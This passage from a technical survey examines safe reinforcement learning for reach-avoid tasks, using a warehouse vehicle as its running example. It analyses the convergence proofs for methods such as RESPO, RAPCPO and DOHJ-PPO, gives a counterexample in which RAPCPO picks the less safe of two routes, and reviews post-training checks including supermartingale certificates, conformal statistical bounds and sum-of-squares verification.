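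Their second value function, Reach-Reach, is for two targets that the vehicle must visit in either order. Suppose it must visit a charger and the dock, and a one-way door leads from the charging area to the dock. Both are within reach at the start, but a vehicle that goes to the dock first can never charge. With target margins ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and with V₁ and V₂ as the values for reaching each target alone, the decomposition is a third reaching problem with the margin

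min{ max{ ℓ₁, V₂ }, max{ ℓ₂, V₁ } }

This quantity is negative where the vehicle is at one target and can still reach the other. Arriving at the dock first does not count, because the value for reaching the charger is positive there, meaning the vehicle can no longer reach it.

### DOHJ-PPO

The theorems assume that the simpler values are already known. The algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, learns them at the same time as the combined value, using the current estimates in the modified margins. It also starts the training runs for the simpler problems at states that the combined policy has visited. Otherwise the avoid policy, whose objective does not include the target, might become accurate only in a safe region far from it.

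Sharpless and colleagues tested both tasks on a hopper, a simulated F-16, a navigation robot and a two-legged runner, with 1,000 trajectories each. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every case, against ten other methods that included RESPO, RC-PPO and the original reach-avoid method. Most of the other methods achieved one of the two objectives at a high rate, but few achieved both on the harder tasks. The original reach-avoid method's shortfall is partly a matter of definition, because its objective does not reward staying safe after arrival.

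They also added noise to the runner's velocities, although the decomposition theorems do not cover random systems. On the Reach-Always-Avoid task, DOHJ-PPO's peak success was 8% to 22% above the next best method's at noise levels up to moderate, and all methods did equally badly at the highest level. With two targets, its lead was over 30% at every noise level except the moderate one, where it was over 15%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they reflect best-case rather than typical performance.

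## What the convergence proofs establish

RESPO, RAPCPO and the joint Bellman equation all have convergence theorems. Those for RESPO and RAPCPO establish that the policy almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy for the stated optimisation problem. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the randomness of training, and does not describe how often the trained vehicle reaches the dock.

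### Learning at several speeds

In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing, while the policy is updated using a critic that is still inaccurate. The proofs separate the two processes by giving each quantity its own learning rate. The ratio of each slower rate to the next faster one must tend to 0. Each rate must also have an infinite sum over all updates, so that learning never stalls, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. At update k, rates of k^(−0.6) for the critics, k^(−0.8) for the policy and 1/k for the slowest quantity meet these conditions. After 100,000 updates, the policy's rate is a tenth of the critics' rate.

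The argument of Ganai and colleagues for RESPO then runs from the fastest quantity to the slowest:

1. The critics learn so fast that the policy hardly changes in the meantime. For a fixed policy their Bellman updates are contractions, so they converge to that policy's exact values.
2. The policy can therefore treat the critics as correct. Each update is a step down the gradient of the objective plus noise that averages to zero. Over many small steps the policy follows a smooth path on which the objective never rises, until no small change lowers it.
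3. RESPO's estimate of the violation probability moves more slowly than the policy, so it always describes a policy that has settled. Its update is also a contraction.
4. The Lagrange multiplier λ moves slowest and climbs until no small change raises the objective. The result is a local saddle point, where the policy cannot lower the objective and λ cannot raise it.

RAPCPO updates its components at three speeds, and the compensation factor φ changes the slowest. Pan and colleagues give a short proof sketch that covers the critics and the policy but not φ. For a fixed policy, φ is an average over successful runs. But each change in φ changes the objective that the policy has just settled on, and a full proof would have to show that this process converges.

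### Which assumptions hold for a robot

| Assumption | RESPO | RAPCPO | With deep networks on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite problem | Finitely many states and actions, limited run length | Finitely many states and actions | Fails, since positions and speeds are continuous |
| Learning rates | Four speeds | Three speeds | Fails if the ratios stay fixed, and training always stops after finitely many updates |
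| Smoothness | Differentiable networks, Lipschitz policy gradient | The same | Holds for some networks, but not for those with kinks, such as ReLU networks |
| Feasibility | One policy has zero cost from every start where the safest policy never fails | One policy keeps V at or below −εφ on the relevant states, for some ε above 0 | Hard to check before training |

RAPCPO's experiments illustrate the second row. The learning rate of φ was a third of the policy's, while the proof requires that ratio to shrink towards 0. The experiments also used a PPO-based version, whose clipped updates the proof does not cover.

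In their proof for RESPO, Ganai and colleagues also assume that the critic networks are wide enough for training to reach the global minimum of the fitting error. Without this assumption, the first step fails, because fitting errors can undo the contraction.

Both papers call their last assumption strict feasibility, which normally means that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. This slack keeps the multiplier from growing without limit. RESPO's costs are never negative, so no policy can do better than zero and there is no slack. A cap on λ has to do the job instead, and Ganai and colleagues derive how large it must be:

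λ_max > R_max / ( (1 − γ) γ^T H P )

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the length of a run, H is the smallest difference between two cost values, and P is the smallest probability of a sampled run visiting a particular state at a particular step. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, H = 1 and P = 0.01, the cap must exceed about 27,000 for runs of 100 steps and about 230 million for runs of 1,000 steps. Multipliers that large would make gradient training very difficult.

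One step in this proof looks doubtful even for a finite problem. It divides the objective at each starting state by 1 minus the violation probability there, and assumes that this doesn't change the best policy. That is correct only if the policy can be optimised separately for each starting state. This condition fails for two vehicles that start in different bays but later use the same aisle, because the policy must drive both through the aisle in the same way.

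### What the policy converges to

Pan and colleagues say in their abstract, conclusion and formal theorem that the policy becomes locally optimal, but in their short section on convergence they say only that it approaches the set of generalised stationary points. The weaker claim fits the algorithm better. RAPCPO switches between two updates, depending on whether a state is inside the estimated feasible set, and the policy can settle at the boundary where the updates switch. Suppose the update pushes a parameter up at speed 1 below the boundary and down at speed 3 above it. The parameter then stays near the boundary, with three quarters of its updates on the slow side, although neither update is zero there. Such a point is stationary in the generalised sense, but it need not minimise any objective.

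Even a true local optimum is only an optimum of the surrogate objective. In RESPO, the surrogate's constraint is zero discounted cost, which still rules out every failure for any γ above 0. In RAPCPO, the constraint is on −V/(Mφ), which differs from the true reach-avoid probability, and the algorithm does not enforce this constraint at every iteration.

Neither theorem restricts how the policy behaves before convergence, so a policy that crashes a million times during training and then improves can still be consistent with both. Ganai and colleagues list the problem of limiting violations during training as open.

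### Two routes to the dock

A small example shows that RAPCPO can converge as its theorem says and still miss the required success probability. The example is not in Pan and colleagues' paper but follows from their equations. The vehicle makes only one decision, choosing between two routes at the start. The short route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.90, and the long route takes 100 steps and succeeds with probability 0.99. Failures happen only at the last step. The required probability is 0.95, so the vehicle should take the long route most of the time. The example uses γ = 0.99 and M = 1.

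| Route | True success probability | Certified bound −V | φ if the vehicle always takes this route | Estimate −V/φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 0.99¹⁰ × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.72 | 0.904 | 0.80 |
| Long | 0.99 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.36 | 0.366 | 0.98 |

The last column ranks the routes correctly, but the policy update does not use it. The algorithm computes a single φ for the starting state from the current policy's mixture of routes and holds it fixed during the update. If the vehicle takes each route half the time, φ is 0.62. The update then compares 0.72/0.62 with 0.36/0.62 and makes the short route more probable. Any other positive φ gives the same ranking because it divides both numbers, so recomputing φ after each update changes the size of the next step but not its direction.

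Training therefore moves towards the short route from every mixture of the two. If the policy takes the short route more than about 10% of the time, the starting state is outside the estimated feasible set, and the update uses only the reach-avoid value. If it takes the short route less often, the state is inside the set and the update also uses cost. A 10-step trip usually uses less battery than a 100-step trip, so reducing cost also favours the short route. The policy ends up succeeding with probability 0.90, although a policy that meets the requirement exists.

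(If the long route used less battery, the two gradients inside the set would be exactly opposed. The projection would reduce both to zero, and the policy would stay where it was.)

The long route scores lower even without the +M penalty for a crash. The indicator equation, which counts crashes as 0, gives the short route 0.81 and the long route 0.36. Training on single samples with ℓ = 0.1 gives 0.80 and 0.36. In each case, discounting lowers the long route's value by more than its higher success probability raises it.

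### Possible repairs

A larger γ can fix this. The long route scores higher when γ⁹⁰ exceeds 0.80/0.98, that is, when γ is above 0.9978. Pan and colleagues used 0.999 in their experiments, which gives the short route a score of 0.79 and the long one 0.89, so this example would not have misled them.

The problem returns when the success probabilities are closer together. Suppose a detour raises the probability from 0.94 to 0.96, and the requirement is still 0.95. At γ = 0.999, the update rejects the detour if it adds 45 steps or more. Raising γ to 0.9999 moves the limit to about 444 steps but makes the contraction ten times weaker, and no fixed γ works for every pair of routes.

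Another option is to let the gradient pass through φ instead of holding it fixed. The update would then follow the estimate −V/φ, which rises steadily in this example as the vehicle shifts to the long route. However, φ equals the discounted success probability divided by the true one, so its gradient includes the gradient of the true success probability, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

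A third possibility is to learn a separate φ for each action. The two routes would then score 0.80 and 0.98, and the vehicle would choose correctly. This approach requires successful runs for every action the policy might compare, including actions it rarely takes. Dividing each action's value by a different number also changes the direction of the update, so the existing convergence argument would no longer apply.

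### The theorems for the joint value

Rao and colleagues prove a stronger result for the joint Bellman equation. Under their assumptions, learning reaches the best return of any safe policy, not just a local optimum. They can prove this because they analyse a table with one entry for every combination of state, action and disturbance, and the policy picks the best entry.

In the proof, the safety value of the current policy is updated quickly and the joint value slowly. The usual theorem for two speeds requires the target of the safety value to change smoothly with the joint value, but here the target can jump. Suppose two aisles have joint values of 10.00 and 9.99, and the policy that takes the first is safe while the policy that takes the second is not. A change of 0.02 in one of the joint values can then switch the policy and make the target jump. Rao and colleagues handle this by allowing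 any weighted average of the possible directions of change wherever actions tie.

They then define a set of safe configurations. A joint value function belongs to this set if, at every state in the largest feasible set, it gives at least 0 to each action that is certain to keep the system in the feasible set, and at most −κ to each action that could let some disturbance push the system out. A policy that picks the highest-valued action therefore always chooses one that keeps the system in the feasible set. By their forward-invariance theorem, if a joint value function is less than κ/2 from the set of safe configurations, its distance from that set shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t). The policy of any joint value function in the set of safe configurations keeps the system safe forever.

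Time t in this formula is the sum of the learning rates so far. At γ = 0.99, the bound on the distance halves every 69 units of t. The first halving takes about 700,000 updates of the whole table if the learning rate at update n is n^(−0.8), and about 10³⁰ updates if it is 1/n, which the theorem also allows.

The starting condition is also strong. An arbitrary initial table is generally not close to a safe configuration, and the theorem does not show that learning brings it close to one. The theorem on the best safe return likewise assumes that the joint values end up in this neighbourhood.

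Both theorems also assume that the safety value is clearly negative for every action that might leave the feasible set, under at least one disturbance that makes leaving possible. Discounting can break this assumption. In the corridor with margins of ±1 and γ = 0.99, the safety value was positive, indicating safety, even when a crash was certain to happen 69 or more steps later. Averaging over random outcomes can also break it, as it did at the blind corner, where the average margin looked safe despite frequent crashes.

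To reach the best safe return, the constant K that converts safety margins into units of reward must be at least

K* = (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

where δ is the lowest safety value, in unscaled margins, that any policy from a safe configuration has at any state in the feasible set. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K* is 1,010. The cap on the joint value is then at least 1,010 × 0.1 = 101. No task value can exceed 101, since it consists of one reward of at most 1 plus a discounted future worth at most 100. The cap therefore never interferes with the choice between safe actions.

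For a real vehicle, δ is probably 0. A vehicle parked exactly half a metre from a shelf is in the feasible set because it can stay there forever, but it has no clearance to spare. Only a grid that leaves out such states gives a positive δ. Another theorem by Rao and colleagues covers this case by bounding the return lost with a finite K. The loss is at most what the agent would give up by keeping its safety value above (2 − γ)R_max/((1 − γ)K) everywhere. With K = 1,000 and the same γ and R_max, this threshold is about 0.1 metres of spare clearance. Keeping that clearance reduces the return only slightly in an open hall but could close off a narrow aisle.

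Rao and colleagues say that neural approximation breaks strict forward invariance. Their theorems are a good reason to train on the equation, but they do not hold for the trained networks, which had a small number of failures.

### Why no theorem gives a number of samples

The proofs for all three methods show convergence in the limit, but they don't give a number of training steps after which the policy is good enough. No proof could give such a number for the true reach-avoid probability without further assumptions.

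Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) can be PAC-learned if and only if its horizon is finite. LTL is a formal language for requirements such as "avoid failure until the target", so it includes reach-avoid tasks. PAC, or "probably approximately correct", is the usual standard for learning from finite samples. It requires the policy to be nearly optimal with high probability after a number of samples fixed in advance from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. A reach-avoid task without a deadline has an infinite horizon, so it cannot be PAC-learned.

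Two waiting bays are enough to show the difficulty. In bay A, a gate to the dock opens with probability q at each step. In bay B, a worker walks into the vehicle with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. For any q > 0, waiting succeeds with probability 1 in A and 0 in B. If q is 10⁻⁸, a learner that spends a million steps in the bays sees nothing happen with probability 0.99. It then cannot tell this warehouse from one where the bays are swapped, and choosing the wrong bay lowers its probability of success from 1 to 0. More steps do not help in general, because q could be smaller still.

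Discounting makes the problem learnable by making the difference between the bays unimportant. At γ = 0.99, the discounted success probability is about one in a million in bay A and 0 in bay B, so either choice is nearly optimal. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition for learnability, which is roughly that a long enough initial part of a run must determine the outcome to any desired accuracy. Discounted success at γ = 0.99 meets this condition, since an arrival after step 459 adds less than 0.01. Undiscounted success does not, because a vehicle that has waited a million steps may still succeed or fail.

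Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) recover a PAC guarantee for reachability by also giving the learner the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target over the runs that reach it. If this average is 100 steps for an optimal policy, at least 90% of its successful runs arrive within 1,000 steps, because otherwise the average would be higher. The learner can then impose a deadline of 1,000 steps and lose at most a tenth of the success probability. In bay A the distance is 10⁸ steps, so the learner knows that a million steps are not enough. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the same quantity for games between several players.

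The expected conditional distance D also limits the harm from discounting. The compensation factor φ is never below γ^D, because the average of γ^T is at least γ raised to the average of T. If D is 100, a γ of 0.9995 keeps φ above 0.95. A designer who knew D for the best route could use this bound to choose γ. RAPCPO instead estimates φ from the current policy's successes, so the estimate gives no information about a slower and safer route that the policy rarely takes.

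Other recent work changes the goal or restricts the problem. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, aim for optimality in the limit, without a bound on the number of samples. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers problems without maximal end components, which are groups of states where some policy can remain forever. The locked parking bay is such a component, and excluding it removes the false solutions of the undiscounted equation. That alone does not bound the number of samples, because the two waiting bays are still allowed, since the vehicle eventually leaves both with probability 1. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) addresses only whether the success probability is exactly 1. In a finite problem the answer depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, but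 a learner may still need many tries to see a rare one. If it knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 6,905 tries without a given transition rule it out with 99.9% confidence.

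## Checking a learned value after training

The convergence theorems do not cover the specific network that training produces, so that network still needs to be checked. The simplest check is to run the learned policy from many states and compare the outcomes with the signs of the learned values. A false success is a state with a negative value from which the policy fails, and a false failure is the reverse.

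### How often learned values are wrong

Hsu and colleagues measured both errors on four simulated systems. In the pursuit game, one car tries to reach a target before another car catches it.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
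| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The exact solution of the training equation never accepts a state from which the task is impossible, so the learned value's false successes come from errors in learning.

Hsu and colleagues compare predicted with actual outcomes but do not give the denominator for their error rates. If 400 of 1,000 test states have negative values, which predict success, and 66 of those predictions are wrong, the false-success rate is 6.6% when divided by all states and 16.5% when divided by predicted successes. For the game, they sampled 15⁶ states (about 11.4 million) and ran the policies for 100 steps from each.

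*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports success from 88.9% of the states that the network accepted in a drone race with 12 state variables, and from 99.2% in a highway overtaking task with 10. The disturbances in these tests were random, so a worst-case disturbance could have caused more failures.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

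Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation (the Bellman error) at sampled states. Li and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning often settles on a poor solution whose loss is close to zero.

A learned value function can have a small Bellman error and still have the wrong sign in most states. Suppose a corridor of 1,000 cells leads to a dock, but a shelf blocks it 10 steps before the end. The Bellman equation discounts only the next value, the margins are ±1 and γ is 0.99. A network that fails to represent the shelf could assign the value −0.99ⁿ to the cell n steps from the dock. This satisfies the equation exactly in every cell except the shelf's, where the network gives −0.904 and the right-hand side is 1. The mean squared Bellman error over the corridor is only 0.0036, and the training loss is exactly 0 if no sample comes from the shelf's cell.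 The sign is wrong in that cell and in all 989 cells behind it.

The contraction property guarantees that if the Bellman error is at most e at every state, the value is within e/(1 − γ) of the exact solution. At γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.01 means the value can be wrong by 1, so the bound is useless when the margins are ±1. At γ = 0.999, the same error means the value can be wrong by 10. The bound also requires the largest error over all states, including those the agent never visited, while a training loss is an average over visited states.

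### Simulating the policy

One can simulate the policy instead of relying on the learned value. Hsu and colleagues use the network as an "untrusted oracle", only to choose actions. They count a state as a success only if a simulated run from it reaches the target without a failure. With an exact simulator and no randomness, the false-success rate is 0 by construction. False-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5% remained for the two cars, as expected if a better policy could succeed from some states where the learned one fails.

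This check takes one simulated run per state, and a safety filter has to repeat it at every control step. It also covers only the simulated conditions. In the pursuit game, the simulated attacker faced the learned defender, which may not be the strongest one. Hsu and colleagues therefore searched for better defences. They divided 50 time steps into ten intervals and let the defender hold one of three steering actions in each, which gives 59,049 sequences. If the worst outcome for the attacker was still undecided, they searched another 50 steps from there.

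On a sample of 500 starting states, this search overturned 33% of the successes that simulation had predicted, but only 1.2% of the predicted failures. Some winning defences looked odd, such as a turn in an unhelpful direction, but they worked because they led to combinations of positions that training had rarely visited, where the attacker's network was inaccurate. Simulation against a learned opponent can therefore miss a large share of the failures.

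### From one run to a neighbourhood of states

To cover disturbances, Li and colleagues calculate how far they could push the system off the simulated path. They simulate the learned policy without disturbances and record its actions. They then consider every start within a distance ε of the simulated one, and every disturbance up to a fixed size. If the system repeats the recorded actions, its distance from the simulated path after t steps is at most

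Δ_t = L^t ε + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) D

L bounds how much the distance between two states can grow in one step, and D bounds how far a disturbance can move the next state. For a vehicle that may start 5 centimetres from the simulated start, with D equal to 1 centimetre, the bound is as follows.

| L | After 15 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 0.35 m |
| 1.1 | 0.53 m | 2.52 m |

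If the margins are distances, the check succeeds when the failure margin stays below −Δ_t up to some step at which the target margin is also below −Δ_t. Every trajectory that starts in the neighbourhood then reaches the target safely. At L = 1.1, the vehicle would need 2.5 metres of extra clearance by step 30, so this check suits short manoeuvres or systems in which small deviations do not grow.

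A second method describes the possible states more tightly and finds the worst margins among them by second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation. It can be less cautious but takes longer. Both checks ran about 10 times per second in the two tasks, for trajectories of 15 and 30 steps.

The computation needed for one check grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but covering a region with ten neighbourhoods along each of 12 dimensions would take a trillion checks. The method is therefore most practical around the current state, where it also allows for sensors that locate the vehicle only to within ε.

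In simulation, every run succeeded when it started from a state that the second method had certified. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified starts, and all 50 attempts succeeded once they had excluded a few crashes, which they attributed to weak batteries and motion-tracking failures. Excluding these crashes is reasonable for testing the mathematics, but such failures still matter to anyone flying the drone. The proof applies to the recorded sequence of actions and does not automatically extend to a policy that reacts at every step.

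### Supermartingales for random systems

Bounding every possible disturbance does not work for Gaussian noise, which has no largest value, and it is too cautious when extreme disturbances are rare. In these cases, a certificate can instead prove a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. The exact −V/M is such a bound, but a network trained on a Bellman equation to approximate the value would rarely pass the certificate check. For example, the exact solution of Xue's discounted equation meets the certificate condition v(x) ≤ γ E[v(x′)] with equality, so even a small error in the wrong direction violates it.

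Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a separate network W on inequalities. For a required probability p below 1, W must meet four conditions:

- W is never negative.
- W is at most 1 at every starting state.
- W is at least 1/(1 − p) in the failure set.
- Outside the target, wherever W is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected next value is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

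A reach-avoid supermartingale is a nonnegative function W that tends to fall as the vehicle moves. For p = 0.9, W starts at 1 or less and must reach 10 before the vehicle can hit anyone. The probability that W reaches 10 is at most 1/10, because a higher probability would raise the average of W above 1.

The fixed decrease rules out waiting forever. W falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below 0, so the expected number of steps before the system reaches the target or W rises to 10 is at most 1/ε. The vehicle locked in its parking bay has no certificate, because its state never changes and so W cannot decrease.

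### The learner and the verifier

Žikelić and colleagues first train a policy with PPO. A learner then adjusts both the policy and W to reduce violations of the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If the check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the training data and makes its grid finer, and the loop repeats. The procedure ends with a proof, or returns "unknown" when time runs out.

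The verifier can evaluate W only at finitely many points, so it needs a bound on what happens between them. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough that each relevant grid point satisfies

E[W(x′)] < W(x) − τK, with K = L_W (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

The constants L_W, L_f and L_π bound how quickly W, the system's dynamics and the policy can change between states. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes W(x) by at most L_W τ. It changes the expected next value by at most L_W L_f (L_π + 1) τ, because the move affects the next state both directly and through the policy's action. The extra decrease τK covers both changes. The verifier bounds the expected next value by dividing the noise into intervals and taking the worst value in each.

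The computation needed for this check grows quickly. Suppose p is 0.9, the nearest failure state is 1 away from a starting state, and L_f and L_π are both 1. W has to rise by 9 over that distance, so L_W is at least 9 and K is at least 27. If the average trip takes 100 steps, W can fall by no more than about 0.01 per step, since it starts at 1 or less. The distance τ must then be about 0.0004. A square of side 2 needs roughly 29 million grid cells of that size, and a cube needs about 500 billion.

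The systems in the experiments were correspondingly small. The method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a system with two state variables, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task, each within three hours. A simpler approach, which certified arrival first and considered safety afterwards, reached 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two and failed on the third.

In another experiment, Žikelić and colleagues trained policies with only 20 iterations of PPO, then tried to certify them without changing them. This failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also adjust the policy, it certified 96.7% on the first system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Well-trained policies might do better. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in continuous time in *Training with Hard Constraints*. Existing deep policies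 often fail to ensure a high reach-avoid probability, and a failed attempt at certification gives little guidance on how to retrain them. They also train the policy and the certificate together.

If the loop changes the policy, the certified policy differs from the one that reinforcement learning produced. For a vehicle that has learned to save battery, the changes could undo some of the savings, because none of the four conditions accounts for battery use.

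### Certifying very high probabilities

The third condition becomes harder to meet as p approaches 1. At p = 0.999999, W must rise from 1 to a million between a starting state and a failure state. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of W instead, which has to rise much less. For a distance of 1, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are:

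| Required probability | Constant for W | Constant for log W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The decrease condition must also change, because taking the logarithm of an average generally gives a different result from averaging the logarithms. With U = log W, log E[exp U(x′)] must be below U(x) by a fixed amount. This is somewhat harder to satisfy than a decrease in the average of U, but Badings and colleagues find that the benefit of the smaller range outweighs the added difficulty. In an example with a required probability of 0.9999, they can use a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

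They also compute tighter bounds on how fast a network's output can change. The usual method multiplies the bounds of the layers, which assumes that every layer reaches its worst case at once. They lower the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4 by weighting neurons according to their effect on the output and using the fact that common activation functions are partly linear. Their verifier refines the grid only where a finer grid could help. If a grid point itself violates a condition, refinement can't fix the violation, so the verifier returns the point to the learner.

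Together, these changes made it possible to certify probabilities up to 99.9999%. The grid still has to cover every dimension, so the changes help more with certifying high probabilities than with handling systems with many dimensions.

### Splitting a task into shorter ones

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, handle longer tasks by chaining certificates. In their test, a point moving with noise must cross nine rooms, from the bottom left to the top right, without touching the walls. The direct method could not certify any policy for the whole trip. They divided the trip into shorter ones between rooms, trained a policy and a supermartingale for each, and certified nine of these with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%.

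The final route has three stages, and the only certified three-stage route in the results has stage probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to the reported 33.0% guarantee for the whole trip, up to rounding. In the plotted runs, the composed policy never hit a wall. The true probability is therefore probably much higher than that guarantee, and most of the gap comes from the certificates rather than the policy.

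Because losses multiply, the paper also tightens the bound for each stage. Suppose W falls on average by at least a factor α per step, and write λ for its minimum in the failure set. If W can rise by at most 0.5 in one step and λ is 10, the system needs at least 18 steps to get from 1 to 10. During that time, the average of W shrinks by α¹⁸, so the failure probability is at most α¹⁸/10 instead of 1/10. With α = 0.99, the guarantee rises from 0.900 to 0.917. (The paper prints 0.918, which uses 20 steps.)

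The gain depends on how fast W falls. If a certificate ensures a decrease of only 0.01 per step and λ is 10, then α is 0.999 and the guarantee rises only to 0.902.

### When the value function is already a supermartingale

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that an ordinary value function can serve as the certificate, without a separate network, for policies that succeed with probability 1 and whose expected arrival time has an upper bound. Suppose the vehicle receives a reward of 1 per step once it is parked at the dock for good, and 0 before. Its value V is then at most 1/(1 − γ), and W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is a supermartingale. Each step towards the dock removes one factor of the discount γ from the future reward, so V rises on average and W falls.

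The result covers any requirement in linear temporal logic. Abate and colleagues ran experiments on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight requirements. For each requirement, they tested one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificate check passed for all eight policies of the first kind and failed for all eight of the second. They calculated the value functions exactly and left learned values and continuous states to future work.

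The certificate may be hard to apply to learned values. At γ = 0.99, a vehicle 100 steps from the dock has a value of 36.6, and one step later it has a value of 37.0. If the network's estimate is 0.2 too high at the first state and 0.2 too low at the second, the rise disappears, so an error of 0.2% of the scale is enough to invalidate the certificate. The theorem also does not certify a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95, which rules out many noisy tasks.

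### Counting successful runs

Statistical tests don't need grids or Lipschitz constants, or even a model if someone can run the real system. Suppose a vehicle completes 1,500 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)^1500, which is below 5% for any q above 0.2%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.2%, regardless of the number of state variables.

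The required number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so guaranteeing a 99.9999% success rate would take about 3 million runs without a failure. The 50 successful drone flights, taken alone, are compatible with a failure rate of 5.8%. Runs of different policies cannot be pooled. Rao and colleagues ran each trained policy 300 times per task, so a policy with no failures in those runs could still have a failure rate of 1%.

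The 0.2% figure also holds only for the distribution of starts and disturbances in the test. Suppose one start in a thousand is in a bay from which the vehicle always crashes. There is a 22% chance that none of 1,500 runs starts there, in which case the vehicle would pass the test. A supermartingale instead gives a bound for every starting state.

Statistical testing can give a valid lower bound on the reach-avoid probability if the tester counts every run that is unfinished after, say, 1,000 steps as a failure. The bound is loose only if many runs would reach the target after the cutoff. In the paper on composed tasks, Žikelić and colleagues object that statistical methods usually do not apply, because no finite run proves that a vehicle will never arrive. The lower bound does not require that proof, because it counts only successes, which a finite run can prove.

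The same kind of test can correct a learned value. The tester draws n starting states, runs the policy from each and finds the lowest learned value among the runs that failed. If that value is −0.12, the vehicle then accepts only states with values below −0.12. A new state can be a false success only if it fails and has a lower value than every test state that failed. Each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to be the failing state with the lowest value, so the probability of a false success is at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.07% for n = 1,500.

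This is the idea behind conformal prediction, which uses the errors on a test sample to give a guarantee for the next case. The 0.07% is a share of all starts, so if the stricter threshold accepts only one start in ten, up to 0.7% of the accepted starts may fail. The guarantee still holds if the network is bad, but few states will be accepted.

Li and colleagues cite recent work that gives probabilistic guarantees for sets learned by DeepReach, which trains networks to solve reachability problems with a fixed time limit. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) uses data to train the certificate itself, with a loss that covers the conditions for reaching, avoiding or both.

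### Computing the certificate from a model

If the equations of the system are known, an optimiser can compute the certificate without reinforcement learning. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) does this for systems with polynomial dynamics and noise of a known distribution. It uses a separate polynomial R(x, i) for each number i of remaining steps, whereas the methods above use one function for the whole run. R(x, i) minus some slack is a lower bound on the probability of success within i steps.

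The proof works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, only states in the target count as successes. With i steps left, R(x, i) may exceed the expected value of the previous polynomial at the next state by at most a stated slack. The guarantee is the lowest value of the last polynomial over the starting states, minus the accumulated slack. The slack is necessary because polynomials are continuous, but the true probability with no steps left jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the target.

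To prove these inequalities for all states at once without a grid, the optimiser writes the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, much as x² − 2x + 1 = (x − 1)² shows that the left side is never negative. The number of terms still grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 8 has up to 45 terms with two state variables and up to 12,870 with eight.

An earlier paper by the same authors, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), computes all the polynomials in one large problem. The new method computes them one after another, treating the previous polynomial as fixed. For 20 steps, this reduces the worst-case computing time by a factor of 441. It also loses some accuracy, because the early polynomials do not take the starting states into account. To compensate, the new method optimises each polynomial to be large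 at sampled states. The samples affect only how tight the result is, since the method still enforces the inequalities everywhere.

On an aircraft model with three state variables and a limit of 20 steps, a single degree-12 polynomial for all steps certified a success probability of 0.086. The sequential method, using degree-20 polynomials, certified 0.956 in about 11 minutes. On a quadrotor with eight state variables, it certified 0.952 for a given controller and 0.978 when it also designed the controller. The earlier method ran out of memory on that system even at degree 2.

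The optimiser handles eight state variables, far more than the pendulum's two, but the comparison favours it because its controllers are polynomials of degree 2, while the supermartingale methods certify neural networks. To check a learned policy this way, an engineer would first have to enclose the network's output between simpler functions, which adds slack. The optimiser also maximises the guarantee without accounting for battery use, so it does not solve the minimum-cost problem.

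A proof of this kind holds only for the model used in it. If the warehouse gets a more slippery floor, the expected next values change and the old inequalities may fail. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how much of a probabilistic certificate's guarantee one can recover after such a change, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers monitoring certificates while the system runs.
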